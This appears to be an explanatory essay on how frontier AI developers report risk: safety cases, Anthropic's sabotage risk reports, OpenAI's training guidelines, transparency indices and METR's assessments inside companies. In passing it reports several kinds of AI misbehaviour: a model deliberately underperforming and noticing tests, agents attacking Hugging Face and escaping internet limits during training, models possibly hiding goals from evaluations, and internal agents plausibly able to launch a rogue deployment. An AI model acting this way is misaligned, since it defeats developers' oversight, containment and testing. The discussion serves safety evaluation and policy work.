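| Testers drew out the model's full ability | Outside guidelines on elicitation, extra training, tracking of new techniques | Attackers may have better data or unpublished techniques |
| The model didn't underperform on purpose | Extra training on correct solutions | The model may have gained the ability to resist such training in a sudden jump |
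| New kinds of attack won't cause unacceptable harm | Monitoring, a plan for revising the case, an emergency plan for taking the model offline | Harm may spread too fast, or the company may not want to withdraw the model |

The safety literature calls the entries in the last column defeaters. For the third claim, Goemans and colleagues list only the review that should rule out such errors, whereas the table lists the error itself.

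Each step also depends on a less obvious claim. If the developer splits a claim into parts, it must show that the parts cover everything, and if it substitutes an exercise for a real attack, it must show that the two are alike. Goemans and colleagues include these extra claims in their diagrams and admit that some have no evidence behind them. For example, they assume that weak elicitation and deliberate underperformance are the only important reasons a test might understate a model's ability.

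The claim about new kinds of attack is the weakest part. Feakins and colleagues object that Goemans and his co-authors give no argument connecting this claim to the evidence. The objection is fair, since monitoring may reveal a new attack soon after it happens but can't show that the model is unable to help with one.

Part of the template is also out of date. In 2024 its authors thought frontier models were very unlikely to be capable of underperforming on purpose, but Astra has since done so when OpenAI instructed it to. OpenAI also can't argue that Astra lacks dangerous hacking ability, because it classifies the model as Critical in cybersecurity. Developers can still use an inability argument for weaker models or other dangers.

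### The same results without the argument

Suppose a developer has all of this evidence but publishes it as a plain list, as in many system cards. With invented numbers, the list might read:

- The model solved 18% of the exercises on finding weaknesses and 9% of those on exploiting them.
- Cybersecurity apprentices solved 30% and 20%.
- Three outside experts reviewed the exercises.
- Extra training on correct solutions didn't raise the model's scores.
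- The company monitors how people use the model.

Most readers would conclude that the model is probably safe, but they wouldn't learn why the developer compared it with apprentices or whether the exercises resemble an attack on infrastructure. They also wouldn't notice if the developer had never considered a whole class of attackers, because a list doesn't show what evidence is missing.

The difference is clearer when new evidence appears. Suppose that three months after the release, a programmer publishes software that doubles the scores of similar models on these exercises. If the developer's model improves as much, it will solve 36% of the first set, which is more than the apprentices did. A reader of the list would have to work out what this means for the release. In a safety case, the news undermines the claim that testers drew out the model's full ability, and therefore the claims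 about the score, the non-expert and the overall risk. The developer's own plan for revising the case then requires it to review the case.

However, the argument in a safety case doesn't improve the evidence, so a weak test is no more informative there than in a list of scores.

### How doubt adds up

An argument can be unlikely to hold even if each of its steps is likely to be true. Suppose an argument has five independent steps, all of which must be true, and the developer is 95% sure of each. The chance that all five are true is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. With ten steps, it falls to about 60%.

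Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried this on a small part of the hacking argument with seven components. To be 95% sure of the conclusion, they had to be 99.3% sure of every component. One of their methods multiplies the probabilities, as above. The other adds up the doubts, so seven doubts of 0.7% make 4.9%, which leaves about 95%. This second method gives a lower limit on confidence even when the steps aren't independent. Barrett and colleagues think developers would find it very hard to reach 99.3% on questions that require judgement about the future, and a full safety case would have many more than seven components.

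A developer can increase confidence in a claim by supporting it with two separate arguments. If each argument has an 80% chance of being right and they are independent, the chance that at least one is right is 96%. But two arguments that rely on the same tests, or on the same team's elicitation, may well both be wrong for the same reason. Barrett and colleagues leave open whether any practical method could reach the confidence that the most serious harms would require.

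They also distinguish the probability in a claim from confidence in the argument for it. If a forecaster's predictions of sun are right 19 times out of 20, that figure describes the forecaster's reliability, not the weather. The distinction matters for objectives such as the one in ten million in Buhl and colleagues' sketch, because a 5% chance that the developer's argument is wrong would matter far more to the decision. Goemans and colleagues avoid numerical objectives because they think a number would suggest more precision than current methods can deliver.

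Barrett and colleagues still think the probabilities are worth estimating, mainly because doing so exposes weak points. They tried using language models instead of an expert panel to make the estimates. This makes the estimates easier to reproduce, but the models could make the same mistake every time.

### From templates to published cases

Inability is one of four types of argument that Joshua Clymer and colleagues described in 2024, in one of the first detailed proposals for AI safety cases. A control argument is that the model could cause harm but its safeguards would prevent it. A trustworthiness argument is that the model could cause harm but can be relied on not to. A deference argument rests on the judgement of AI advisers that the developer has good reason to trust. As models become more capable, developers will have to rely more on these three, for which the evidence is harder to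 collect.

The UK AI Security Institute began a research programme on safety cases in 2024, and its researchers have since sketched a safety case based on AI control and published a list of unsolved problems. Google DeepMind and Anthropic included safety cases in their frameworks. Other researchers have tried to make safety cases easier to build. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), for example, sorts claims, arguments and evidence into types that developers can combine into templates.

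Anthropic (2025) published the first attempt at something similar for a real model in its Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report, which assessed whether Claude Opus 4 might take harmful actions of its own that contributed to a catastrophe. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) put that risk at "very low, but not fully negligible" in a summary of the work, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found the conclusion unsurprising but the precedent important, because no developer had made "something like a safety case" before.

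The report was practice for the "affirmative case" that Anthropic's policy at the time required once a model reached a certain level of ability in AI research. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) quotes the requirement that the company identify the most pressing risks from models with misaligned goals and explain how it has reduced them to an acceptable level. Anthropic had judged that Opus 4 was below the ability level that triggered the requirement, so no release depended on the report. The company stopped collecting evidence on 20 August 2025 and finished the report on 26 October, a delay that would be awkward if a release depended on it. It published the report with some passages redacted, along with reviews by its own Alignment Stress-Testing team and by METR.

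Anthropic's later *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 shows the structure more clearly. It has chapters built around numbered claims, which METR (2026) lists in its review. The first is that any model Anthropic trains with its current methods is relatively unlikely to have dangerous, consistent goals of its own. The second is that Anthropic's tests found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6. The third is that Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from those tests.

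The second claim gives little assurance without the third, because a model that could hide its goals would pass the tests anyway. Anthropic supports the third claim partly by noting that Opus 4.6 was unreliable on complex tasks, but that support will weaken as models improve. Signs of the problem have already appeared elsewhere. Apollo Research found that Astra often remarked on being tested. Anthropic now publishes risk reports at intervals, so it will have to defend the third claim repeatedly.

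### OpenAI and the argument for continued training

These examples all concern finished models. OpenAI turned to the training stage after its agents attacked Hugging Face and another agent got past the internet restrictions on a training run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and doubts that AI safety cases can easily match the rigour of those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

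The guidelines cover how to train a model so that it behaves as intended, how to contain it during training, how to monitor it and how to investigate incidents. They include keeping tamper-proof records of agents' activity. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that they apply only to reinforcement learning, not to internal or external deployment.

Buhl and colleagues wouldn't call a list of good practices a safety case. A developer could follow all of OpenAI's guidelines without explaining why they reduce the risk enough for a particular model. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator thezvi doubts that the guidelines would be enough but thinks fully implementing them would put OpenAI far ahead of current practice.

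OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning on its frontier models on 1 October, three days after the date of the guidelines, Singh reported for Reuters in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. Singh also reported that the research groups METR and Redwood Research had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. In a safety case, such a finding would be a defeater for the claim that the company can contain its models, and the company would have to answer it for the argument to hold.

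By November OpenAI was describing safety cases as an existing process. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that the company reviews a model's safety before each stage, from research to internal use to release, and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee the decisions. These reviews would give managers a better basis for their decisions, but outsiders can assess the reasoning only if OpenAI publishes it.

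Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, have since proposed extending the idea to the whole industry. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), they want companies to prove they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass a shared capability limit. For the first limit, the proof would focus on whether people can still monitor the model.

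They would set the limits mainly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that laboratories' perplexity figures are hard to compare, and outsiders can't verify the ones OpenAI has published. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits. A company that writes a sound safety argument might therefore still dispute whether it had reached the point where one was required.

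### Writing to persuade

The strongest evidence against safety cases comes from an industry that had used them for years. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a recent safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official inquiry, concluded in the 2009 Nimrod Review that a careful case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. The people who prepared the actual case assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for about 30 years, and they treated the work as a paperwork exercise. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, left many hazards unresolved. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved the work without reading the manufacturer's reports.

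Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues that people whose job is to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. This confirmation bias can affect even honest people. It is a particular danger for an AI company that has already trained an expensive model and announced a release date, because by then a report that supports the release is the easiest one to write.

A tidy argument can also hide weak evidence. In a diagram of the argument, a box that contains a large experiment looks much like a box that contains one expert's opinion. The arrows between boxes may make readers think someone has checked each step when the developer has only assumed it. Readers are less likely to mistake a messy list of test results for a proof.

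Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, argues that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning that they make people reason worse, and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that his objection applies to safety cases as AI researchers have used them rather than to safety cases in general. In established industries, engineers start a safety case when development starts and revise it until they retire the system. They identify hazards, try to design them out, reduce the ones that remain and record which risks the company has accepted. An aeroplane is safe to fly because of decisions its engineers made throughout its development, and test flights are only one part of the evidence.

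AI developers, by contrast, mostly train a model first and then look for reasons to believe it is safe. Feakins and colleagues warn that this could lead to "paper safety", in which the document only confirms a decision already made. They add that AI researchers justify safety cases by citing the record of such cases in other industries, but that this justification fails if the researchers leave out the methods behind that record.

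This criticism is convincing for release decisions, though OpenAI's guidelines on training partly address it. Safety cases are also limited in practice, because engineers understand jet engines much better than anyone understands how training produces a model's behaviour. Goemans and colleagues don't think a complete safety case for a frontier model is feasible yet, so they offer a template for one part.

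Defenders of safety cases suggest three precautions. The first is to assign people to argue against the safety case. Clymer and colleagues briefly recommended that a reviewer read it alongside a "risk case", an argument that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases rather than accompany them. But this objection doesn't show that assigning critics is a bad idea. Barrett and colleagues recommend another way to do it, in which challengers have the explicit task of finding flaws in the developer's reasoning.

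Barrett and colleagues also want some of those challengers to come from outside the company. In Anthropic's pilot, the company's own stress-testing team and an outside organization, METR, each reviewed the report. QinetiQ's part in the Nimrod case shows that an outside reviewer protects against mistakes only if it has enough time and access and is willing to disagree.

The third precaution is to publish the defeaters. Some that Goemans and colleagues list are embarrassing for developers, such as the commercial pressure to choose tests the model will fail. Publishing such a doubt makes it harder for readers to miss and for the developer's own managers to ignore. But a developer can also publish a doubt without answering it, as Goemans and colleagues do with several of theirs because they offer only a template. Barrett and colleagues would have developers rank defeaters by how likely they are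 to be true, how much they would damage the argument and how much effort they would take to resolve. In a published case, that ranking would let readers see whether the developer had dealt with the serious doubts or only the easy ones.

### Which judgements a developer must defend

A developer that follows all this advice still decides for itself which claims need defending. The public list of value judgements that Martino Lena proposed for the EU's AI Office in November 2026 would take that decision away from companies. The list would cover a model's whole life, from identifying risks to monitoring after release, and each company would have to state the principles behind its choices.

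Her proposal builds on the AI Office's existing powers. Since August 2026, the Office has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. The Code of Practice requires companies to justify some choices, including the level of risk they accept, but lets them decide how much justification is enough.

Besides OpenAI's rule on refusals, the list would include the company's decision to release Astra even though the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor. It would also include Anthropic's decision not to give the UK AI Security Institute access to Mythos 5.1 before release, a few days before the company committed to hosting outside evaluators. Martino Lena argues that as long as companies don't have to present such decisions as choices, critics have little to dispute and regulators can't easily hold anyone responsible if things go wrong.

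The hacking template requires several judgements of the same kind, about how much cyber risk is acceptable, which attackers to consider, how similar an exercise must be to a real attack and when to stop trying to elicit more ability. In an ordinary safety case, a developer could treat any of these as a technical detail. With a public list, every company would have to answer the same questions, and the AI Office could see which companies gave unusual answers.

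The list wouldn't dictate the answers, so it would keep the flexibility that Feakins and colleagues value in safety cases and fear that fixed standards would remove. But companies could satisfy it with a paragraph of bland justification at each point. Martino Lena expects comparison between companies to expose the weaker answers, which seems likely where their choices differ. If all the leading developers made the same convenient choice, the AI Office would need its own standard before it could object.

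## Third view: a report must cover everyday harms, data, labour and energy as well as catastrophe

OpenAI and Anthropic both decide whether a model is fit for release mainly by testing for severe dangers, such as help with biological weapons. Supporters of a broader report object that AI has mostly caused other kinds of harm so far. They want developers to also describe a model's training data, the people who prepared that data, the energy the model consumed and what customers do with it after release.

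### The case for a broad report

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did, has 362 entries for 2025, up from 233 for 2024. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, describes three of them, none of which would have been detected by testing whether a model can help make a pathogen. Grok, xAI's chatbot, praised Hitler after an update that relaxed its filters. Fraudsters used fake videos of the Chinese actor Jin Dong to persuade fans, mostly older women, that they were in a private relationship with him. Scammers copied the website of Joann Fabrics, a bankrupt American retailer, and stole shoppers' card details.

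These counts are weak evidence about which risks matter most. The database's editors depend on submissions and lean towards English-language news, so part of the increase may reflect more attention. A catastrophe that has never happened can't appear in a list of incidents, however likely it is. But the list does show how AI is harming people today, and a report confined to extreme dangers has little to offer those people.

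Supporters of a broad report also argue that only developers can supply some of the information. Anyone with access to a chatbot can test it for bias or hate speech, but outsiders can't discover how many people labelled the training data, in which countries and for what pay, or how much computing power the training took. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues conclude that only developers can report with authority on the sources of their data, the labour of content moderators, costs and infrastructure. Even developers sometimes lack information they need. One person interviewed for the paper complained that some computing providers won't reveal a data centre's postcode, which makes its environmental impact harder to estimate.

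### What developers report now

Reuel and colleagues read 186 reports that developers had published with their models and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. They looked for seven topics: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups of people, environmental impact, privacy, financial cost, and the labour of preparing data and moderating content. A report scored 0 on a topic if it did not cover it, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result with little explanation, and 3 for enough detail to interpret the result. Developers averaged 0.77 and outside evaluators 2.64.

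Part of that gap comes from how the researchers found their sources. They searched for outside studies by topic and kept peer-reviewed ones, which were likely to describe a test, while a developer's report got a zero for every topic it skipped. The scores also measure how much detail a source gives, not how good the test was.

Only 8% of developers' reports mentioned the labour of data workers or moderators. The average score for environmental cost fell from 2.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 three years later. Those quarters included only 4 and 11 models, but the decline continued over many quarters. Developers used to publish such figures, so difficulty alone can't explain why they stopped.

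Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people who worked for developers. One said that the environment had become "a touchy subject" and that companies avoided looking bad by reporting nothing. Another said that bias was "something we downplay" in the current political climate, and that social-impact tests often run only when they help sell the product, affect business results or satisfy a regulator. Ten interviews can't represent an industry, but these answers are consistent with the decline in reporting.

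Developers disclose much more about what their models can do. Stanford HAI compared seven leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and found that most of their developers published scores on the same few tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding. Its table for nine tests of safety and responsible behaviour is mostly blank, and only Claude Opus 4.5 has results for more than two. The nine include a test of social bias, but also one of hacking and one of knowledge useful for weapons, so the blanks don't show that companies neglect everyday harms in particular. Stanford HAI notes that companies do run internal safety tests but rarely use a shared set that would let readers compare models.

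### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The fullest list of what a broad report could contain is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers from Stanford, MIT and Princeton started in 2023. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that other products can be built on. The researchers score each company on 100 indicators. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) sets out the latest version.

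| Part | Indicators | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream (making the model) | 34 | Training data (20), computing power, energy, emissions and water (9), training methods and code (3), cost and staff organisation (2) |
| Model | 30 | Basic facts (4), access (4), capabilities (4), risks (5), mitigations (5), release (8) |
| Downstream (using the model) | 36 | Usage data (5), products and customers (7), monitoring after release (7), rules for the model's behaviour (4), protections for products built on it (5), rules for users (5), accountability (3) |

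Ten indicators directly concern the model's safety. Five cover risks: which ones the developer considered, whether it tested for them before release and published the results, whether outsiders could repeat those tests, who outside the company tested the model before release, and whom the developer contracted to evaluate the model's risks. The other five cover mitigations: what the developer did to reduce risks, which measure addresses which risk, how well the measures work, whether outsiders could check that, and how the developer prevents theft of the model. Another indicator, on risk thresholds, belongs with these ten. A generous count would reach 26 by adding indicators on monitoring, accountability and protections for products built on the model. These include bug bounties, reports of misuse and rules to protect whistleblowers.

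Under the other 74, developers should name their five largest sources of each kind of data and disclose the pay and location of data workers, the energy, carbon and water that the final training run consumed, and the cost of the model. They should also disclose its architecture, which large customers and governments use it, and how usage divides between countries.

A company earns one point for a sufficient disclosure and nothing otherwise, so a figure for water use counts as much as a published safety test. Wan and colleagues made several indicators stricter in 2025. A company could previously earn a point by saying its model was capable of "text generation", but now it must list the capabilities it specifically trained the model to have. It must also publish the code and prompts for a test to claim that outsiders can repeat it.

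Other changes made points easier to earn. If a cloud provider holds the energy figures, a developer can get the point by saying so and naming the provider. This is reasonable when the developer doesn't know the figures, but readers can wrongly assume that it disclosed them. Writer, which sells AI to businesses, scored 100% on usage data, although it told the researchers that it lacked information on how customers used its models.

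For the 2025 edition, the team contacted 23 companies. Seven spent four to six weeks writing their own reports. The team wrote reports for six more from public sources, with help from an AI agent that searched for material the team had missed. Two researchers scored each indicator separately and agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores. The companies then had a week to respond. Their corrections and new disclosures raised the average score by almost ten points, so a score also depends on how much effort a company put into answering.

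### Why the average fell

| Edition | Companies | Average | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40.69 | 95 |

The rise in 2024 came largely from a change of method. In 2023 the team scored what companies had already published. In 2024 it asked them for reports, and the companies made new information public on an average of 16.6 indicators each. Readers benefited, but this doesn't mean that companies had become more open without being asked.

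The fall in 2025, which the researchers and others usually give as 58 to 40, is harder to interpret. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that changes in the indicators, companies and reporting methods may all have contributed. Their figures for individual companies allow an estimate of how much the change in companies mattered.

The nine companies in both editions averaged about 55 in 2024 and 49 in 2025, a fall of five or six points. The five companies that dropped out had scored better than these nine, which accounts for about three more points of the overall fall. The four newcomers, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, averaged 21.5 and lowered the overall average by more than eight points. So about two-thirds of the 17-point fall came from the change of companies.

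Mistral, a French developer, fell by 37 points, which accounts for most of the decline among the nine that stayed. It had replaced an open model with a closed one as its flagship and hadn't written its own report. The other eight fell by only one or two points on average, but some of their scores changed much more. IBM rose by 31 points and Writer by 16, while Meta fell by 29 and OpenAI by 14.

The new indicators make even these comparisons uncertain. Of the 100, 55 are new, 36 derive from older ones and 9 are unchanged, so a company could lose points without withdrawing any information. The best evidence that some companies became less open comes from their answers to the same question in both years. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 and gave no answer in 2025. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, stopped publishing the energy and emissions of its training, and Meta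 named the type of chip it had used but no longer the number. Several influential companies did begin to withhold facts they had once published, but the average score of 40 does not show an industry-wide collapse in openness.

The 13 companies' disclosures in 2025 varied by subject. Twelve published tests of what their models could do, and four published risk tests at release. None measured how far its training data overlapped with the questions in its tests. Companies earned an average of 15% of the points on the properties of their training data, compared with 69% on release, which covers items such as terms of use and change logs. Ten of the 13 disclosed none of the key facts about environmental impact. Only IBM and Writer gave the cost of their models, $10 million and $7 to 8 million.

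### Reporting what happens after release

The Index measures whether a company publishes usage data, but shows little about what the public could learn from it. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and civil society groups, examines this more closely in its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026). The report reviews more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports on 13 providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Alibaba.

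The assessment covered four practices: sharing usage information, enabling and sharing research on effects on society, reporting incidents and policy violations, and sharing user feedback. According to *Report on foundation model impacts released* (Smith, 2026), it divided these into 19 processes. It rated the leading companies separately from the rest. The leaders had made significant progress on usage information and moderate progress on the other three practices. The rest had made limited progress on reporting incidents and moderate progress on research and feedback. For usage information, the organisation's online summary rates the rest as "limited" in one table and "moderate" in another.

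Partnership on AI concludes that the public has more information than ever about how people use AI and how it might affect jobs, but still doesn't know how common harms and serious incidents are. Providers report child sexual abuse material, for instance, but the frequency of other misuse is unknown. They have published research on the threat to entry-level jobs, but none on the risk of abuse their own data workers face. Partnership on AI found that providers that host their own services can study usage without compromising privacy. Anthropic had already published an analysis of a million conversations with its Claude models.

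### The case for a narrow report

Other people accept that energy, labour and bias matter but still want to leave them out of a safety report. They think the report's main purpose is to show whether the company should release the model and under what protections. A finding about hacking can change that decision, as it did for GPT-6 Astra, but a figure for water consumption can't, because the company already used the water during training.

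This argument is good for water but less convincing for everyday harms. If xAI had tested the Grok update for hate speech and been required to publish the result, it might have delayed the update. A report can also influence decisions other than release. Reuel and colleagues stress that customers and governments use these documents to decide whether to adopt a system, and some of them will care about bias or emissions.

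Supporters of a narrow scope also think that companies are more likely to complete a short list. The Index provides some evidence for this. In 2024, 74% of the companies its team approached agreed to submit reports, but in 2025 only 30% did, according to the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). One company that declined said its team was too busy. Anthropic, which gave feedback on the report the Index team wrote for it, used the same sentence about proprietary information for 27 indicators. Amazon acknowledged that it had disclosed nothing publicly on 33 indicators, and Google acknowledged the same for 30.

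But the low grades that Reed and colleagues gave three detailed reports against the STREAM checklist suggest that a short list isn't necessarily easier to satisfy. Every company in the Index publishes its terms of use and a change log, but hardly any publish their energy use. Companies seem to respond more to how burdensome a disclosure is than to the number of items. Fourteen companies did answer all 100 questions in some form in 2024, when the Index was new.

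A third argument is that a broad list rewards companies for disclosing facts unrelated to danger. IBM earned 95, the highest score in the Index's history, with Granite 3.3, which belongs to a family of models for business customers. Its risk tests covered explicit content, deception, discrimination, harmful information, violence, substance abuse and leaks of personal data. The Index counts these as risk tests, so a company can earn the point for risk testing without testing for biological weapons or hacking. Wan and colleagues could reply that they measure openness and make no claim about safety, unlike the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group whose index grades companies' safety practices.

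The boundary between the two kinds of fact is also less clear than the argument assumes. The overlap between training data and test questions is a fact about data, but it also determines whether a score on a dangerous-capability test is meaningful. The amount of computing power used in training roughly indicates how capable a model is likely to be, and usage data can reveal whether people are misusing it. Google gives a different reason for withholding some of these facts. It argues that figures for computing power and model size, combined with details of architecture and training data, could help competitors and attackers work out how to reproduce its methods.

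### Which rules take the narrow scope

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 focuses mostly on catastrophic risk. It requires the largest developers to summarise their assessments of that risk, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice also covers only severe risks: chemical, biological and similar weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Google added harmful manipulation to its own framework after the Code named it, which suggests that a narrow rule can change which risks a company considers.

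EU law is broader on training data. The AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of it, even if they haven't signed the Code and their model poses no severe risk. Wan and colleagues expect this requirement to raise scores in future editions of the Index, and they aligned their indicators with the EU's template. For most other information, the Code only encourages companies to consider publishing what they document. Rishi Bommasani, who leads the Index, also helped write the Code, so the two aren't fully independent.

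### OpenAI under both scopes

OpenAI's result in the 2025 Index shows how much the choice of scope can matter. The second score below counts only the ten indicators on risks and mitigations, using the percentages Wan and colleagues give for each subject.

| Company | Whole Index, out of 100 | Rank | Risks and mitigations, out of 10 | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| Writer | 72 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
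| AI21 Labs | 66 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| Anthropic | 46 | 4 | 7 | 2 (joint) |
| Google | 41 | 5 | 3 | 7 |
| Amazon | 39 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| OpenAI | 35 | 7 | 7 | 2 (joint) |

OpenAI moves from seventh to joint second because it publishes a lot about risks and almost nothing about how it makes its models. It scored zero on computing power, the properties of its training data and basic information about the model. The Index assessed the o3 model, but the Astra card follows the same pattern. Writer falls because it disclosed everything the Index requires on computing power but earned only four of the ten safety points.

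With only ten indicators, one more or fewer disclosure can move a company several places. IBM also comes first under both scopes, so a company that answers nearly everything does well on either. The comparison shows that a reader interested in dangerous capabilities and one interested in data workers can fairly reach opposite opinions of the same company's openness. It doesn't show whether OpenAI's model was safer or more dangerous than Writer's.

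### Separate documents, or a core with annexes

One way to serve both readers is to publish separate documents. Companies that take part in the Index already publish their transparency reports separately from their system cards. Europe similarly keeps the training-data summary separate from the rules on severe risk. In July 2026 Partnership on AI published a draft, *AI Disclosure Recommendations*, to help companies decide which material information about AI to include in their financial and sustainability reports. Information is material if it is important enough to require disclosure, but sustainability rules differ on whether it must be important to investors or also to the people affected.

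Sustainability reports have an established form and an audience that understands energy figures. But they usually cover a whole company over a year, so readers may not be able to tell how much one model consumed. Startups may not publish one, since none of the seven in the 2025 Index was publicly traded at the time. And if training data is described in a different document from the safety tests, few readers will notice when one casts doubt on the other.

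Alternatively, a single report could have a compulsory core and annexes. The core could contain the tests that inform the decision to release a model, and the few facts about data and computing power that readers need to interpret them. The annexes would cover labour, energy and wider effects. A company could reuse them for several models, because its contracts with data workers probably change more slowly than its models. Some of the developers whom Reuel and colleagues interviewed wanted standard templates but warned that these must be practical. Reuel and colleagues also suggest shared public tools for reporting energy use, which would lower the cost for small developers.

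Companies might treat the annexes as optional, as many developers on Hugging Face did with the risk sections of their model cards. A regulator could prevent this by requiring an answer under every heading, even if the answer is that the company doesn't know or won't say. Google's refusals in the Index are more useful than a missing section because some give specific reasons, which a reader can dispute.

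Neither arrangement can include usage data on the day of release, because customers haven't yet used the model. The developer can predict who will use it and for what, but it can only publish the actual figures months later, by which time it may have changed the model several times.

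## Fourth view: a report must follow a company's models over time, including before release

Developers usually give a new frontier model to their own staff weeks or months before the public can use it, and they often change it after launch. A report published on launch day describes the model only at that point. Supporters of the fourth view, most prominently METR, want developers to report regularly on all their important models, whether or not they are about to release one.

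### What a launch report misses

METR argued in January 2025, in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, that a test shortly before release comes too late for some dangers. Employees could misuse a powerful model that the company hasn't released, and AI agents working inside the company could act against its wishes. METR accepted that openness sometimes conflicts with security, so it didn't ask companies to publish everything about unreleased models. It asked them to publish their policies for deciding when to scale up, for disclosing dangerous capabilities and for limiting the risks of internal use. It also asked for much stronger protection for whistleblowers, to reassure the public that companies follow these policies.

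The period before release can be long. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, says that Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking ability, for at least six weeks before the company announced it. Anthropic finished training three more models between July and October 2026 and hadn't released any of them when METR described them in November, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026).

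Unreleased models can change what a report concludes. Anthropic tracks its progress with an index that combines many benchmark scores. In the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, it estimated that the index was rising 1.7 times as fast as before October 2025. METR's November estimate was higher, at 1.9 times, because it included unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR's 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so the two estimates are compatible. But Anthropic's safety framework attaches consequences to a doubling of the rate, and readers of the card didn't have the newest evidence on how close the company was to that point.

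Developers also loosen filters, retrain models and learn from accidents when they have no launch planned. For example, a rule tied to product releases would not have required OpenAI to explain its agents' attack on Hugging Face.

Launch reports are still necessary. Outsiders who want help with a weapon mostly can't use a model until the company releases it, so launch is the right time to report on that danger. Dangers from the model itself, or from people inside the company, start earlier. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls periodic assessment of a company "much more promising" than assessment at launch specifically for risks from misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue goals their developers didn't intend.

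### What METR asks companies to share

In June 2025 METR published *What should companies share about risks from frontier AI models?*, which it describes as a set of areas for transparency with specific technical questions that a developer could answer. According to PulseAugur's automated summary, *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*, METR wants developers to say more about how they train their models and what their internal models can do, even if those models are never released to the public.

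METR recognised that the answers could give away information competitors would want, and that a duty to disclose risks could encourage companies not to look for them. It therefore suggested that developers could give some answers only to government bodies, outside researchers or a trusted intermediary.

Restricting who can read a report addresses the worry about competitors fairly well. It does less about companies that avoid looking for problems, because a company may fear a regulator as much as the press. Outside testing works better against this, since the company no longer decides alone what to look for.

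METR has since moved in this direction. In *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, it offers to work with developers on their internal incidents and whether training might hide evidence of worse problems, on whether their agents could do serious harm without anyone noticing, and on how much AI is speeding up their research.

### METR's assessments inside the companies

METR first tried a company-wide assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, covering 16 February to 16 March 2026. It published the results in *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) on 19 May. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning. Each also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was.

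METR then wrote a private report for each company. The companies decided which of their non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR left the rest out of the public report. It sent them a draft a week before publication but did not need their approval, unlike with its June post on GPT-5.6 Sol.

The public report assesses whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that could withstand serious efforts to stop it. It expected this to change considerably within months.

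METR acknowledges several weaknesses in the pilot. Any company could have withdrawn without public notice until it approved the use of its information, so a company that disliked the findings could have kept itself out of the report. Companies could also remove or anonymise facts about themselves, and METR mentioned this only where it judged the missing facts highly relevant to its conclusions. In a few cases METR left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor important to the assessment. It also avoided inviting comparisons between companies, partly to protect its working relationships with them. METR stands by its conclusions but wants later assessments to have clearer standards for what companies must disclose to the assessor and to the public.

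METR had tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. The second exercise it lists ran from August to October and was deeper, but covered only Anthropic.

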